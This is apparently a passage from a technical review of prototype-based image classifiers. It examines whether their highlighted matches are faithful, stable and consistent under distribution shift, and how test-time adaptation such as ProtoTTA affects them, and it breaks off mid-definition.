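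### Training a match to depend on its own region

Sacha and colleagues also propose two changes to training. The first is an alignment loss. The network processes a training image as usual, and the software picks a random prototype of the correct class and blacks out everything except the region where that prototype's map is highest. The network then processes the masked image, and the loss penalises the difference between the two similarity maps:

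alignment loss = ‖s − s′‖

Here s is the prototype's map on the full image, and s′ is its map on the masked image. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%.

The second change, masked training, adds almost no overhead. Half of the training images have one to six random rectangles greyed out, replaced with noise or overlaid with noise. Each rectangle spans 10% to 50% of the image in each direction. The network therefore has to recognise birds with parts of the scene missing, which discourages it from relying on distant context.

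| ProtoPNet on birds | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 places | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Masked training only | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.8 places | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Masked training and alignment loss | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 places | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Masked training alone produced most of the improvement in activation and rank, and gave the best accuracy before and after the alteration. Adding the alignment loss made the boxes steadier but lowered accuracy by two to three points. The alignment loss without masking reduced the activation change to 2.9%, but accuracy on the altered images was 66.5%, slightly lower than with standard training.

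On photographs of cars, masked training alone barely affected ProtoPNet's activation change, which was 28.3%, compared with 28.4% under standard training. With both remedies, the activation change fell to 1.3%, and accuracy on the altered images rose from 78.1% to 86.4%. Using both remedies is therefore safer for a new dataset, even though masking alone looks better on birds.

TesNet needed only masked training, which reduced its activation change on birds to 0.1% and its location change to 9.0%. ProtoPool barely improved with any combination. At best, its location change was 30.0% and its activation change 8.4%. Its scoring rule probably explains much of this. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its maximum similarity, so that prototypes which respond everywhere score low. The activation therefore depends on every cell, and training cannot confine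 it to the box.

Replacing the backbone also helped. ProtoPNet with VGG-16 had an activation change of 7.0% and a rank change of 1.2 places under standard training. Sacha and colleagues suggest this is because VGG-16 has a narrower receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues build on the same idea in PixPNet, a pixel-grounded design that restricts the backbone so that a cell can respond only to a limited region, and displays that region as the match. They report better interpretability scores without a loss of accuracy. This restriction guarantees that nothing outside the region affects the match, whereas the alignment loss only makes such an effect less likely.

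### Redrawing the heatmap

Another option for a trained network is to keep the match and improve how it is visualized. Xu-Darme and colleagues compare two ways of tracing the winning cell's similarity score back through the backbone to the pixels. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image ten times, measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel each time, and averages the results, which the researchers then multiply by the pixel values. Prototypical relevance propagation divides the score among the units of the previous layer and repeats this layer by layer back to the image.

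To test each picture, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the original similarity remained at the winning cell. The less that remains, the better the picture has identified the pixels the match depends on. Their scores convert into the average share of similarity that remained across these deletions:

| Network and test images | Stretched map | SmoothGrad | Relevance propagation |
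|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, full bird photographs | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

All four networks have a ResNet-50 backbone. For ProtoTree on full bird photographs, deleting the pixels that the standard display highlights had almost no effect, so the display was highlighting the wrong pixels. The differences are smallest for cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the frame, so even a badly placed highlight tends to land on it.

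A misplaced highlight can make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5% of the highlighted area overlapped the bird. For ProtoTree on test images, this happened in 51.9% of matches with the standard display, which would suggest that the network often compares branches and sky. The figure fell to 14.5% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% with relevance propagation. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, the method made little difference, with 8.8% of matches under the threshold in the standard display, 8.0% with relevance propagation and 6.1% with SmoothGrad.

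The two corrected visualisations of ProtoTree give considerably different figures for how often it uses the background. Relevance propagation did better in the deletion test, so its figure is more credible, but a user who saw only one figure would not know how much it depends on the method. The standard display can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which it hid a network's reliance on an artefact in the images. Whether a box falls on the object or the background therefore does not establish whether the network is biased.

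The deletion test also gives a rough idea of how many pixels a match depends on. Using relevance propagation on the prototypes' own training images, Xu-Darme and colleagues found that deleting less than 2% of the image, about the area of one grid cell, usually removed over four fifths of the similarity in ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. With VGG-19 it took about 7%. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that VGG-16 did well because of its narrow receptive field, though the backbones differ and a cell responds mostly to only part of its receptive field.

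### Dividing the match among the pixels

Wolf and colleagues take a more principled and much more expensive approach. They require an explanation to satisfy a set of axioms. For instance, a pixel that has no effect must get no credit, and the credits of all pixels must add up to the change in the score. The stretched heatmap violates both. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, satisfy all of the axioms. The Shapley value of pixel i is

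ψᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of pixels, S runs through all sets of the other pixels, and f(S) is the network's output when a neutral value replaces every pixel outside S. In other words, a pixel's credit is the average difference it makes when it joins the others in a random order.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has too many subsets of pixels to test them all, so Wolf and colleagues use an approximation that passes averages and variances through the network. One run then takes the place of many. They also modify ProtoPNet by removing the logarithm from its score and capping the feature values. One image still takes about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow for routine use but practical for auditing a few important cases.

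They tested the result by deleting pixels, in order of credit, from the training image that each prototype came from. In every experiment, the deletion score was over a thousand times larger with Shapley values than with the stretched heatmap. That ratio may make the heatmap look worse than it would in an ordinary ProtoPNet, because the test measures squared distance rather than the usual similarity score. The distance starts at zero, where ProtoPNet's logarithm is so steep that a rise to just 0.0004 lowers the similarity score from 9.2 to 7.6.

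The Shapley pictures show credit spread over most of the image. In a network trained to recognise pneumonia, the standard display placed almost all of the prototypes in the background of the X-ray. The Shapley values highlighted parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues conclude that these prototypes cannot be shown as small crops. The Shapley pictures are harder to read, and the researchers acknowledge that producing an explanation both faithful and easy to understand remains an open problem.

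This need not contradict the finding that a small share of the pixels can account for most of a match, because deleting a few critical pixels can destroy a match even when the rest of the image also contributes to it. But it does mean that even a well-placed, tight highlight leaves out some of what the score depends on.

### Whether the displayed matches settle the class

Counts that Soria and colleagues published in November 2025 show that the ten strongest matches usually would not determine the class, even if every box marked exactly the right pixels. Their method uses abductive explanations, a concept from formal logic. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input such that the network assigns the same class to every input that shares them.

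In the penguin example, the strongest match is the royal penguin's beak, with an activation of 8. If the user knows only this, each of the other four activations could be anywhere from 0 to 8. The check assigns the values that most favour the rival class, the emperor penguin. Both emperor prototypes get 8, as does the black back, which counts more towards the emperor, and the royal crest gets 0. The emperor would then score 216 to the royal penguin's 120, so the beak match alone does not determine the class.

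The algorithm next adds the second-strongest match, the emperor's neck patch at 3. The three hidden activations can then be at most 3. In the worst case the emperor penguin scores 81 and the royal penguin 95, so these two matches guarantee "royal penguin". The algorithm keeps adding matches until the predicted class is guaranteed to outscore every other class.

An explanation could also list how close individual cells are to individual prototypes. Since the distances between prototypes are known, each listed distance limits how close that cell can be to every other prototype. This sometimes gives shorter explanations on small images, but explanations for bird images averaged 10,653 distances, and those for misclassified birds needed all 98,000 pairs of cell and prototype.

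The number of matches needed depends heavily on the design. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the method to other kinds of similarity and compared five networks on birds:

| Design | Accuracy | Strongest matches needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
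| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net needed 18 matches on average, but the standard deviation was 38, so some images needed many more. ProtoPool has so few prototypes that its 67 matches are nearly a third of them. PIP-Net's advantage did not hold on the pets dataset, where it needed the 131 strongest matches, compared with 99 for ProtoPNet.

PIP-Net did much better on pets with a method that uses its sparse weights. The method first lists every prototype that contributes to the predicted class, which determines that class's score exactly, and then adds others only where needed to rule out a rival class. It needed an average of 30 matches. Choosing which matches to show can therefore help as much as showing more of them, and ranking them by strength is not always best.

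These guarantees hold for any image that produces the listed activation values, whichever pixels produced them, so they cannot be used to check whether a box is in the right place.

### A related proof about dictionary explainers

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ties a loss of fidelity directly to distribution shift, but for a different kind of explanation. It studies explainers attached to already trained networks, mostly language models. Such an explainer learns a dictionary of directions and describes the network's internal activations as combinations of a few of them. A shift can turn the activations towards directions that the dictionary covers poorly.

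They define the gap as the distance between two subspaces, the one the dictionary mainly covers and the one that contains most of the energy of the shifted activations. They then prove that

(γ / 2) × gap² ≤ extra loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d) / 2) × gap²

The extra loss is how much more of the shifted activations the dictionary's subspace misses than the best subspace of the same size does. λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest energies in any principal direction, and γ is the drop in energy between the last direction in the best subspace and the first one outside it. If γ is positive, any gap between the dictionary's subspace and the best one causes extra loss.

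The proof concerns how much of the activations the dictionary can represent, not whether the explanation identifies what caused the output. Lim and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 shows the difference. Rotating the dictionary closed the gap completely but lowered a measure of causal faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the dictionary after the rotation left a small gap but raised the measure to 0.96.

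The geometric picture partly applies to prototype networks. Their prototypes also stay fixed while a shift moves the feature vectors, possibly in directions that the prototypes do not distinguish well. But the theorem does not apply, because a prototype network does not reconstruct activations. A dictionary explainer is a separate model meant to reconstruct the network's activations, so it can fail while the network works as before. In a prototype network, the displayed scores and the class totals change together when the feature vectors move.

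Lim and colleagues can remedy this by realigning a dictionary without affecting the model it explains, but moving the prototypes to follow shifted feature vectors would change the classifier's predictions as well as its explanations.

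## Measuring whether a prototype keeps its meaning

Altering the pixels outside a box can show whether the evidence lies inside it, but not whether a head prototype has matched a head. Checking that requires knowing where the head is. The bird dataset has part annotations that mark up to 15 body parts in each photograph, such as the beak, throat, wings and tail. Huang, Xue and colleagues used these annotations to define two scores that later papers often report (*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, 2022).

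### Consistency and stability

For both scores, the software enlarges a prototype's similarity map to the size of the image and draws a box of 72 × 72 pixels, about a tenth of the image's area, around the map's highest point. For prototype j and image x, it then makes a list, oⱼ(x), with a 1 for each annotated part inside the box and a 0 for each part outside.

The consistency score uses all test images of the prototype's own class. For each part i, it starts from the share

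aᵢ = (images with part i inside the box) / (images in which part i is visible)

A prototype counts as consistent if this share is at least 0.8 for at least one part. The network's score is then

consistency = (number of consistent prototypes) / (number of prototypes)

One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo, for example, scored 0.97 because it activated on the head in nearly every image. Another prototype of the same species activated variously on the wing, belly and feet, and scored far below the threshold.

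The stability score compares the list for each image with the list for the same image after adding noise ξ:

stability = average over prototypes of [ (images with oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ)) / (images of the class) ]

The two lists must agree on all 15 parts. If the noise shifts a box slightly, so that it still contains the beak but not the throat, the match counts as changed.

The main version uses random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a supplement, Huang and colleagues also tested adversarial noise, optimised to lower the ten highest values in the prototype's similarity map and raise the ten lowest. Another variant uses random noise but replaces the part lists with a requirement that the boxes before and after overlap by at least 80%. These are the results with a ResNet-34 backbone:

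| Design | Consistency | Stability, random noise | Stability, adversarial noise | Stability by box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 18.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.1% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 39.9% | 38.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 36.5% | 41.4% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 53.1% | 56.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 60.8% | 70.4% |

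Only about one in seven of ProtoPNet's prototypes reliably matched the same part. The parts inside the box around a prototype's matched region stayed the same in 53.8% of cases under random noise and 26.2% under adversarial noise.

The adversarial figure is not necessarily milder than Hoffmann and colleagues' 93%, which is the share of images in which noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches, using the same backbone. If each of five matches independently had a 26% chance of keeping its parts, at least one would fail to keep them in about 99.9% of images.

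The overlap requirement is strict, since a box that slides sideways more than 8 pixels fails it. The gap between ProtoPNet's 53.8% and 35.1% means the box moved past the limit while the list of parts stayed the same in roughly a fifth of cases or more. Some of these boxes may have moved within one part of the bird, and others from one patch of background to another.

### Where newer designs stand

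Huang and colleagues' own network trains the final feature grid to keep the spatial layout of an early layer, and its scores remain competitive. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) split an ordinary trained classifier's final weights for each class into a few part-like components, which leaves its predictions unchanged. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) clusters the image patches of each class and uses the cluster averages as prototypes. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* (2025) introduces IVPT, which attaches prototypes to several layers of a vision transformer. Carretero and colleagues report scores for OPAL, PIP-Net and LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape.

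| Design | Year | Consistency | Stability, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 2023 | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Post-hoc prototypes (ResNet-34) | 2024 | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| LucidPPN | 2025 | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| Non-parametric prototypes (five per class) | 2025 | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| IVPT | 2025 | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| OPAL | 2026 | 50.5% | 75.9% |

None of these designs leads on both scores. PIP-Net is the most stable, but only half of its prototypes are consistent. Carretero and colleagues point out that LucidPPN's high consistency may come partly from a separate part-discovery model that guides its training. Even 89.7% is less reassuring when an explanation shows several matches. If each of five matches independently had that chance of keeping its part, all five would do so only 58% of the time.

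Small differences in this table mean little, because the backbones, image sizes and numbers of prototypes vary. Two of the 2025 papers also report results for the original ProtoPNet on the same type of backbone, DINOv2 ViT-B, a transformer pretrained without labels. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* reports a consistency of 1.3% with five prototypes per class, while *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* reports 27.6%, a larger gap than any in the table.

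### High scores for the wrong reasons

If a prototype matches the background both before and after the noise is added, both of its lists of parts are empty, so the match counts as stable. This could inflate the scores considerably, since background prototypes are common. *Diverse by Design* (2026) found that five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the American goldfinch showed background. If those five stayed on the background and the other five changed parts in every image, the stability for this species would still be 50%.

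The ProtoPNet with 1.3% consistency on DINOv2 had 63.8% stability. With three prototypes per class, consistency fell to 0.8% and stability rose to 68.4%. The stable matches may have been on the background, since the heatmaps were mostly off the bird in the paper's two example photographs. Low consistency alone doesn't prove this, because a prototype could land on the wing in one image and the tail in another, and keep its place in both when noise is added. The boxes for prototypes of the same class overlapped by 88% on average, so the network was making nearly the same comparison five times.

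Reporting both scores together exposes this failure but not a second one, because neither formula includes the training patch that the user sees as the prototype. If the patch shows a head but the prototype always matches the tail in test images, the prototype is perfectly consistent and may be perfectly stable, even though every match is semantically wrong. A direct test would compare the part in the test image with the part in the training patch.

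The scores don't measure faithfulness either, because they use a box taken from the enlarged similarity map. In Tan and colleagues' design, the class score averages the match over all locations, so the highest point on the map supplies only part of the evidence.

Box size also affects the results. Enlarging a box around the same point can add parts but not remove any, so consistency cannot fall as the box grows. Stability approaches 100% at both extremes, because a tiny box contains no annotated points and a huge one contains them all. A 72-pixel box covers about 10% of an image 224 pixels wide, but only 2% of the 518-pixel images that IVPT uses. Scores at these two image sizes are therefore comparable only if the evaluator scales the box with the image.

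A third measure, purity, is how consistently a prototype's ten best-matching training patches show the same part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) used it to test a method for splitting prototypes that mix two parts, such as one that matched both heads and wings. Splitting ten of them raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. But purity measures a prototype only on its ten closest matches, and a shifted image may match it far less closely.

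### Accuracy and the two scores

Huang and colleagues found that more accurate designs generally had higher consistency and stability, and that ProtoPNet was more accurate on species with more consistent prototypes. They argue that this is expected, because a network that compares a head with a stomach should often choose the wrong class. If the relation were strong enough, researchers could measure accuracy on shifted images instead of using part annotations.

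Two networks tested on DINOv2 had similar accuracy but very different shares of consistent prototypes. ProtoPNet classified 88.2% of birds correctly, but only 1.3% of its prototypes were consistent. Huang and colleagues' network classified 90.1% correctly, and 67.8% of its prototypes were consistent. Carretero and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OPAL. Their variant without competition or maxima was almost as accurate as the full design, but its stability was 65.1%, compared with 75.9% for the full design.

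### Mild changes and unfamiliar backgrounds

*Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* interprets IVPT's stability score as evidence of resilience to distribution shifts. That is a large extrapolation from a test that added random noise to bird photographs. A backbone that averages out random noise may still respond strongly to the systematic changes that come with a new scanner or hospital.

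*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, by Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, includes more kinds of change. They trained ProtoPNet (with and without pruning), ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, on four datasets. Two were the usual bird and car datasets. The third, NICO, contains ten kinds of animals in varied surroundings, and they divided its photographs by colour so that the training and test images had different backgrounds. On the fourth, AWA2, the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes of 50 animal species.

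The evaluation has 22 measures in five groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Output-completeness | How much a match changes when noise alters the pixels outside the highlighted region |
| Continuity | How much matches and class scores change under mild alterations of the whole image |
| Contrastivity | How different the prototypes are from one another, and how far apart they match |
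| Covariate complexity | How much the highlighted regions overlap the object, the background and annotated parts |
| Compactness | How many prototypes and weights the network uses |

They calculated the prototype quality measures only for the five strongest matches in each image, the ones a user would probably see. The output-completeness measures extend the earlier measures of location change and activation change.

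The continuity test is the most relevant to distribution shift. It raises an image's brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifts its hue slightly, adds 5% noise, blurs it a little and compresses it as a JPEG at 90% quality, all at once. The test then measures how far each match moves on the grid, how much its strength and rank change, and how much the class scores change.

ProtoPNet was more sensitive to these alterations on NICO than on birds or cars, even though it classified 90.0% of the NICO images correctly, compared with 70.2% of the birds and 82.6% of the cars. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that ProtoPNet relies on simpler features when the task is easier. Colour and rough shape may be enough to tell ten kinds of animals apart, and ProtoPNet's training doesn't specifically encourage it to learn features that are robust to changes in lighting.

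This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of task difficulty. The NICO network also had 50 prototypes instead of about 2,000, and its test images had unfamiliar backgrounds. Those backgrounds might have produced more locations that matched a prototype almost equally well, so that a mild alteration could move the best match from one to another. Retraining on a random split of NICO, so that the test images had familiar backgrounds, would help separate these explanations.

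ProtoPool was more robust than ProtoPNet on NICO and AWA2. PIP-Net was the most robust design overall, but its training gave it an advantage in this test. It receives two altered versions of each training image and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. The alterations include changes in brightness and colour, much like those in the test. The other networks also trained on altered images, but their objectives had no term that keeps prototype assignments consistent across versions. PIP-Net's result shows that this kind of training works for changes that resemble the training alterations, but the changes caused by a new scanner may not resemble them.

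In the example images from NICO and AWA2, PIP-Net focused more on the background than it did in the bird and car images, while ProtoPool focused more on the object. PIP-Net was still the most accurate design on NICO, at 91.4%. A model can therefore have a stable match and predict the correct class while highlighting a patch of grass, though a few example images don't show how often this happens.

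The evaluation could not count such cases because NICO, the dataset with a shift in background, has neither part annotations nor outlines of the animals. Only the bird dataset had the part annotations needed for a part-consistency score, but it had no shift in background. The score was low for all the designs and slightly better for PIP-Net.

### Scoring explanations when the class is right

Monitoring the predicted classes can miss a change in the evidence behind them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates this with a model that adds two numbers. In training, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In use, the ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution, but the first number now contributes most of the total. The example concerns Shapley values, but the distribution of a prototype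 network's class totals can likewise stay the same while the evidence changes.

What users need to know is how often the explanation is wrong when the class is right. A test would run the network on shifted images with part annotations and keep only those it classifies correctly. For each of these, it would take the prototype that contributes most to the predicted class, which is the one with the highest product of activation and weight. It would then check whether the prototype matched the part shown in its training patch:

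part retention = (correctly classified shifted images with the top prototype on its part) / (correctly classified shifted images)

In an invented case, a network classifies 800 of 1,000 shifted images correctly, and the top prototype is on its part in 600 of those:

| | Top prototype on its part | Top prototype elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong class | 60 | 140 | 200 |
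| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Part retention is 75%, so in a quarter of the 800 correct classifications, the strongest evidence comes from a match in the wrong region. These mismatches don't lower accuracy, because the predicted class is still correct.

An average over all 1,000 images would give 66%. With the same accuracy and the same average, anywhere from 460 to 660 of the correctly classified images could have their top prototype on its part, so part retention could be anywhere from 57.5% to 82.5%. The stability score doesn't determine part retention either, because it averages over all test images of a class, including the ones the network misclassified.

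To tell whether the shift caused the misplaced matches, the evaluator also needs the clean versions of the same 800 images. If the top prototype was on its part in 760 of the clean versions, part retention fell from 95% to 75%. If it was on its part in only 600, retention was already 75% before the shift, so the shift made no overall difference. Comparing with all clean images would be misleading, because the images that the network still classifies correctly after a shift are probably the easier ones.

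As a second check, for faithfulness, the evaluator could alter the pixels outside the highlighted region in each of the 800 images and see whether the prototype's activation holds. Some of the 600 apparently good explanations might fail because the activation depends on the background. Some of the 200 misplaced matches would pass, confirming that the network used the wrong region.

No published study appears to report part retention on naturally shifted or corrupted images. Hoffmann and colleagues came close by starting from correctly classified photographs, but they used noise designed to move the matches. *ProtoTTA* examines corrupted images with other measures, such as activation consistency, weighted prototype alignment and ratings by a vision-language model. Schlinge and colleagues measured changes in both matches and class scores, but averaged the two separately.

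Researchers could calculate part retention under corruptions with existing data. Noise, fog or compression doesn't move a bird's beak, so the clean photograph's annotations remain valid. Huang and colleagues also computed their scores on PartImageNet, which covers 158 classes of everyday objects and animals, and IVPT's evaluation adds PASCAL-Part. Including these datasets would make the result less dependent on birds.

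Misplacement is harder to measure at a new hospital, because its images show different patients and radiologists would have to mark the relevant structures again. They might be able to mark a small sample, but it would give only a rough estimate. With 800 correct classifications, a misplacement rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 80, the margin is nearly 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 35%.

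## Corrupted images and updating the network at test time

Corruptions are convenient for studying distribution shift because the same photograph exists with and without the damage. *ProtoTTA*, a workshop paper from April 2026 by Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues, measures how much severe corruption harms three prototype networks. It then updates a few of their parameters while they are in use, without labels, to try to repair them, and examines how this affects the prototypes.

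### Accuracy under thirteen corruptions

The three networks differ in design and task. ProtoViT classifies birds with 2,000 prototypes, each made of four pieces. ProtoPNet grades prostate cancer in microscope images of tissue with 50 prototypes, ten per class. ProtoPFormer distinguishes 120 dog breeds with 1,800 prototypes.

Abootorabi and colleagues applied 13 standard corruptions at severity 5, the highest level. Four add noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) and two add blur (Gaussian and defocus). Three imitate weather or light (fog, frost and brightness), and four are digital changes (contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion).

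| Test images | ProtoViT, birds | ProtoPNet, prostate tissue | ProtoPFormer, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.4% | 63.4% | 90.75% |
| Noise | 40.5% | 13.0% | 49.1% |
| Blur | 40.9% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Weather and light | 58.1% | 31.2% | 56.3% |
| Digital changes | 64.1% | 48.4% | 60.9% |
| Average of all 13 corruptions | 51.9% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

On noisy images, the tissue classifier scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. The noise probably caused it to assign most images to a class that was rarely correct.

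Abootorabi and colleagues trace the errors to the pattern described earlier, in which the correct species' prototypes lose activation and other prototypes match strongly. In their example images, the similarity maps also shift from the bird to the background or specks of noise. In their main example, however, the misleading matches are on the bird itself. The network mistakes a noisy photograph of a bronzed cowbird for a crested auklet because auklet prototypes match the area around the beak and crown. The researchers don't count how often each kind of error occurred.

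### Updating a network without labels

Test-time adaptation means updating some of a network's parameters on unlabelled images while the network is in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates methods that prepare the network during training from those that work on any trained network. ProtoTTA is in the second group, whereas a related method, TIDE, needs special training with labelled concepts.

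Without labels, an adaptation method needs some other signal to improve on. The usual choice is the entropy of the class probabilities:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, and 90% and 10% give 0.33. The best-known method, Tent, adjusts the network to lower the entropy, which makes its predictions more confident. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that this assumes more confident predictions are more often correct.

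Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which standardise the features, then multiply each one by a learned scale and add a learned shift. It adjusts these scales and shifts, which are few but affect all later layers.

Abootorabi and colleagues compare ProtoTTA with Tent and three other methods. EATA skips images that seem unreliable and penalises large departures from the original network. SAR looks for parameter values at which small changes have little effect. Memo makes the network's predictions agree across altered copies of an image. All four methods work on the class probabilities without using the prototypes.

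### How ProtoTTA works

ProtoTTA takes a batch of 128 images, runs the network as usual, and records each image's predicted class and its similarities to the prototypes. It then maps each similarity to a number between 0 and 1. It rescales cosine similarities linearly from the range −1 to 1, so 0 becomes 0.5. For ProtoPNet, it first converts the distances with a logarithmic formula like the one ProtoPNet uses for its scores. If a prototype has several pieces, ProtoTTA averages the highest-scoring ones.

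Next comes a filter. ProtoTTA learns from an image only if at least one prototype matches it more strongly than a set threshold. For the images that pass, it calculates

loss = (1 / |R|) × Σ over images i in R of [ cᵢ × Σ over prototypes p in P of wₚ H(sᵢₚ) ]

H(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

R is the set of images that passed the filter, and P is the set of prototypes belonging to the image's predicted class. cᵢ is the network's confidence in its prediction, wₚ is the prototype's weight for that class, and sᵢₚ is the rescaled similarity. H is the binary entropy, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The loss scores each prototype separately because class probabilities must sum to 100%, whereas a head, a wing and a tail can all match at once.

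Finally, the optimiser takes one step to reduce the loss. It changes the normalisation layers and a few other parameters. In a transformer, these are the biases of the attention layers, through which patches exchange information. In ProtoPNet, they are the 1 × 1 convolutions, which recombine the numbers within each cell. The prototypes stay fixed.

In an invented example, the predicted species has three prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and the network's confidence is 0.7:

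| Prototype | Cosine before | Rescaled | Entropy | Cosine after | Rescaled | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Wing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Tail | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.61 |

The entropies add up to 1.85 before the update and 1.55 after it, so the image's loss falls from 1.29 to 1.08. The two strongest matches become stronger and the weakest becomes weaker.

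The slope of H at s is log((1 − s) / s), which is −1.39 for the head, −0.41 for the wing and +0.41 for the tail. The loss therefore pushes matches above 0.5 up and matches below 0.5 down, and pushes the head more than three times as hard as the wing. The formula does not include location, so if the head prototype had matched foliage at the same strength, the loss would have pushed that match up just as hard.

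### Accuracy after adaptation

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested a hybrid called ProtoTTA+ on two datasets. It adds ordinary class entropy to the prototype loss. On prostate tissue, class entropy made up 30% of the combined loss.

| Method | Birds | Prostate tissue | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.9% | 31.6% | 52.8% |
| Memo | 52.5% | 55.4% | not reported |
| SAR | 52.5% | 55.7% | 42.9% |
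| Tent | 54.0% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| EATA | 58.9% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| ProtoTTA | 60.1% | 55.2% | not reported |
| ProtoTTA+ | not reported | 55.8% | 57.7% |

On birds, ProtoTTA recovered about a quarter of the points that the network had lost (8.2 of 33.5). It led EATA by only 1.2 points, and the published spreads show variation across corruptions, not across repeated runs. But ProtoTTA beat EATA on all 13 corruptions, which makes a chance result less likely. It also needs no training data, whereas EATA uses about 2,000 training images, which a hospital that bought its classifier might not have.

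ProtoTTA raised accuracy by 15 points on noisy bird images but by only 4 on blurred ones. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that matching patches depends on fine detail, which blur destroys. In their conference poster, they call blur the hardest corruption for prototype image classifiers. This matches the results for the adapted bird and dog classifiers but not for the tissue classifier, which did worse with changed contrast (43.8%) and fog (47.9%) than with either kind of blur.

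On prostate tissue, ProtoTTA gained nearly 24 points while learning from only 1.2% of the images, but all the adaptation methods scored similarly, between 53.8% and 55.8%. Batch normalisation may explain most of the gain. This ProtoPNet's normalisation layers standardise features with averages from the training images, and adaptation methods commonly replace these with averages from the current batch. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) treats that replacement as a method in its own right. Testing it alone on the corrupted tissue would show how much the prototype loss contributes. The small share of images used doesn't rule out a contribution from the loss, since 1.2% amounts to one or two images per batch, enough to trigger an update in many batches.

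On birds, Abootorabi and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of ProtoTTA | Accuracy on corrupted birds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60.12% |
| No filter | 56.33% |
| Updating all adaptable parameters | 51.86% |
| Updating normalisation layers only | 59.41% |
| Strongest piece instead of an average of the top pieces | 60.04% |
| All prototypes instead of the predicted class's | 60.11% |
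| No weighting by confidence or importance | 60.03% |

The filter and the choice of which parameters to update matter far more than the details of the loss. Updating all adaptable parameters eliminated the benefit. When only the normalisation layers are updated, ProtoTTA's lead over EATA shrinks to half a point, so more than half of the lead depends on also updating the attention biases.

In these tests, Abootorabi and colleagues reset the network to its original state before each new corruption. They also ran it on about 5,500 images with Gaussian noise without resetting it, and accuracy showed no downward trend. A classifier in a hospital would run for much longer, and the shift could change during that time.

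### Testing the two prototype measures

To see whether adaptation restored the original matches, Abootorabi and colleagues introduced two measures of the prototypes. The first is activation consistency:

activation consistency = average over images of [ (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖) ]

The formula is the cosine similarity between a, the list of all prototype activations on the clean image, and a′, the list for its corrupted version after any adaptation.

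The second measure, weighted prototype alignment, takes the most strongly activated prototypes for an image and calculates what share of their contribution comes from the true class:

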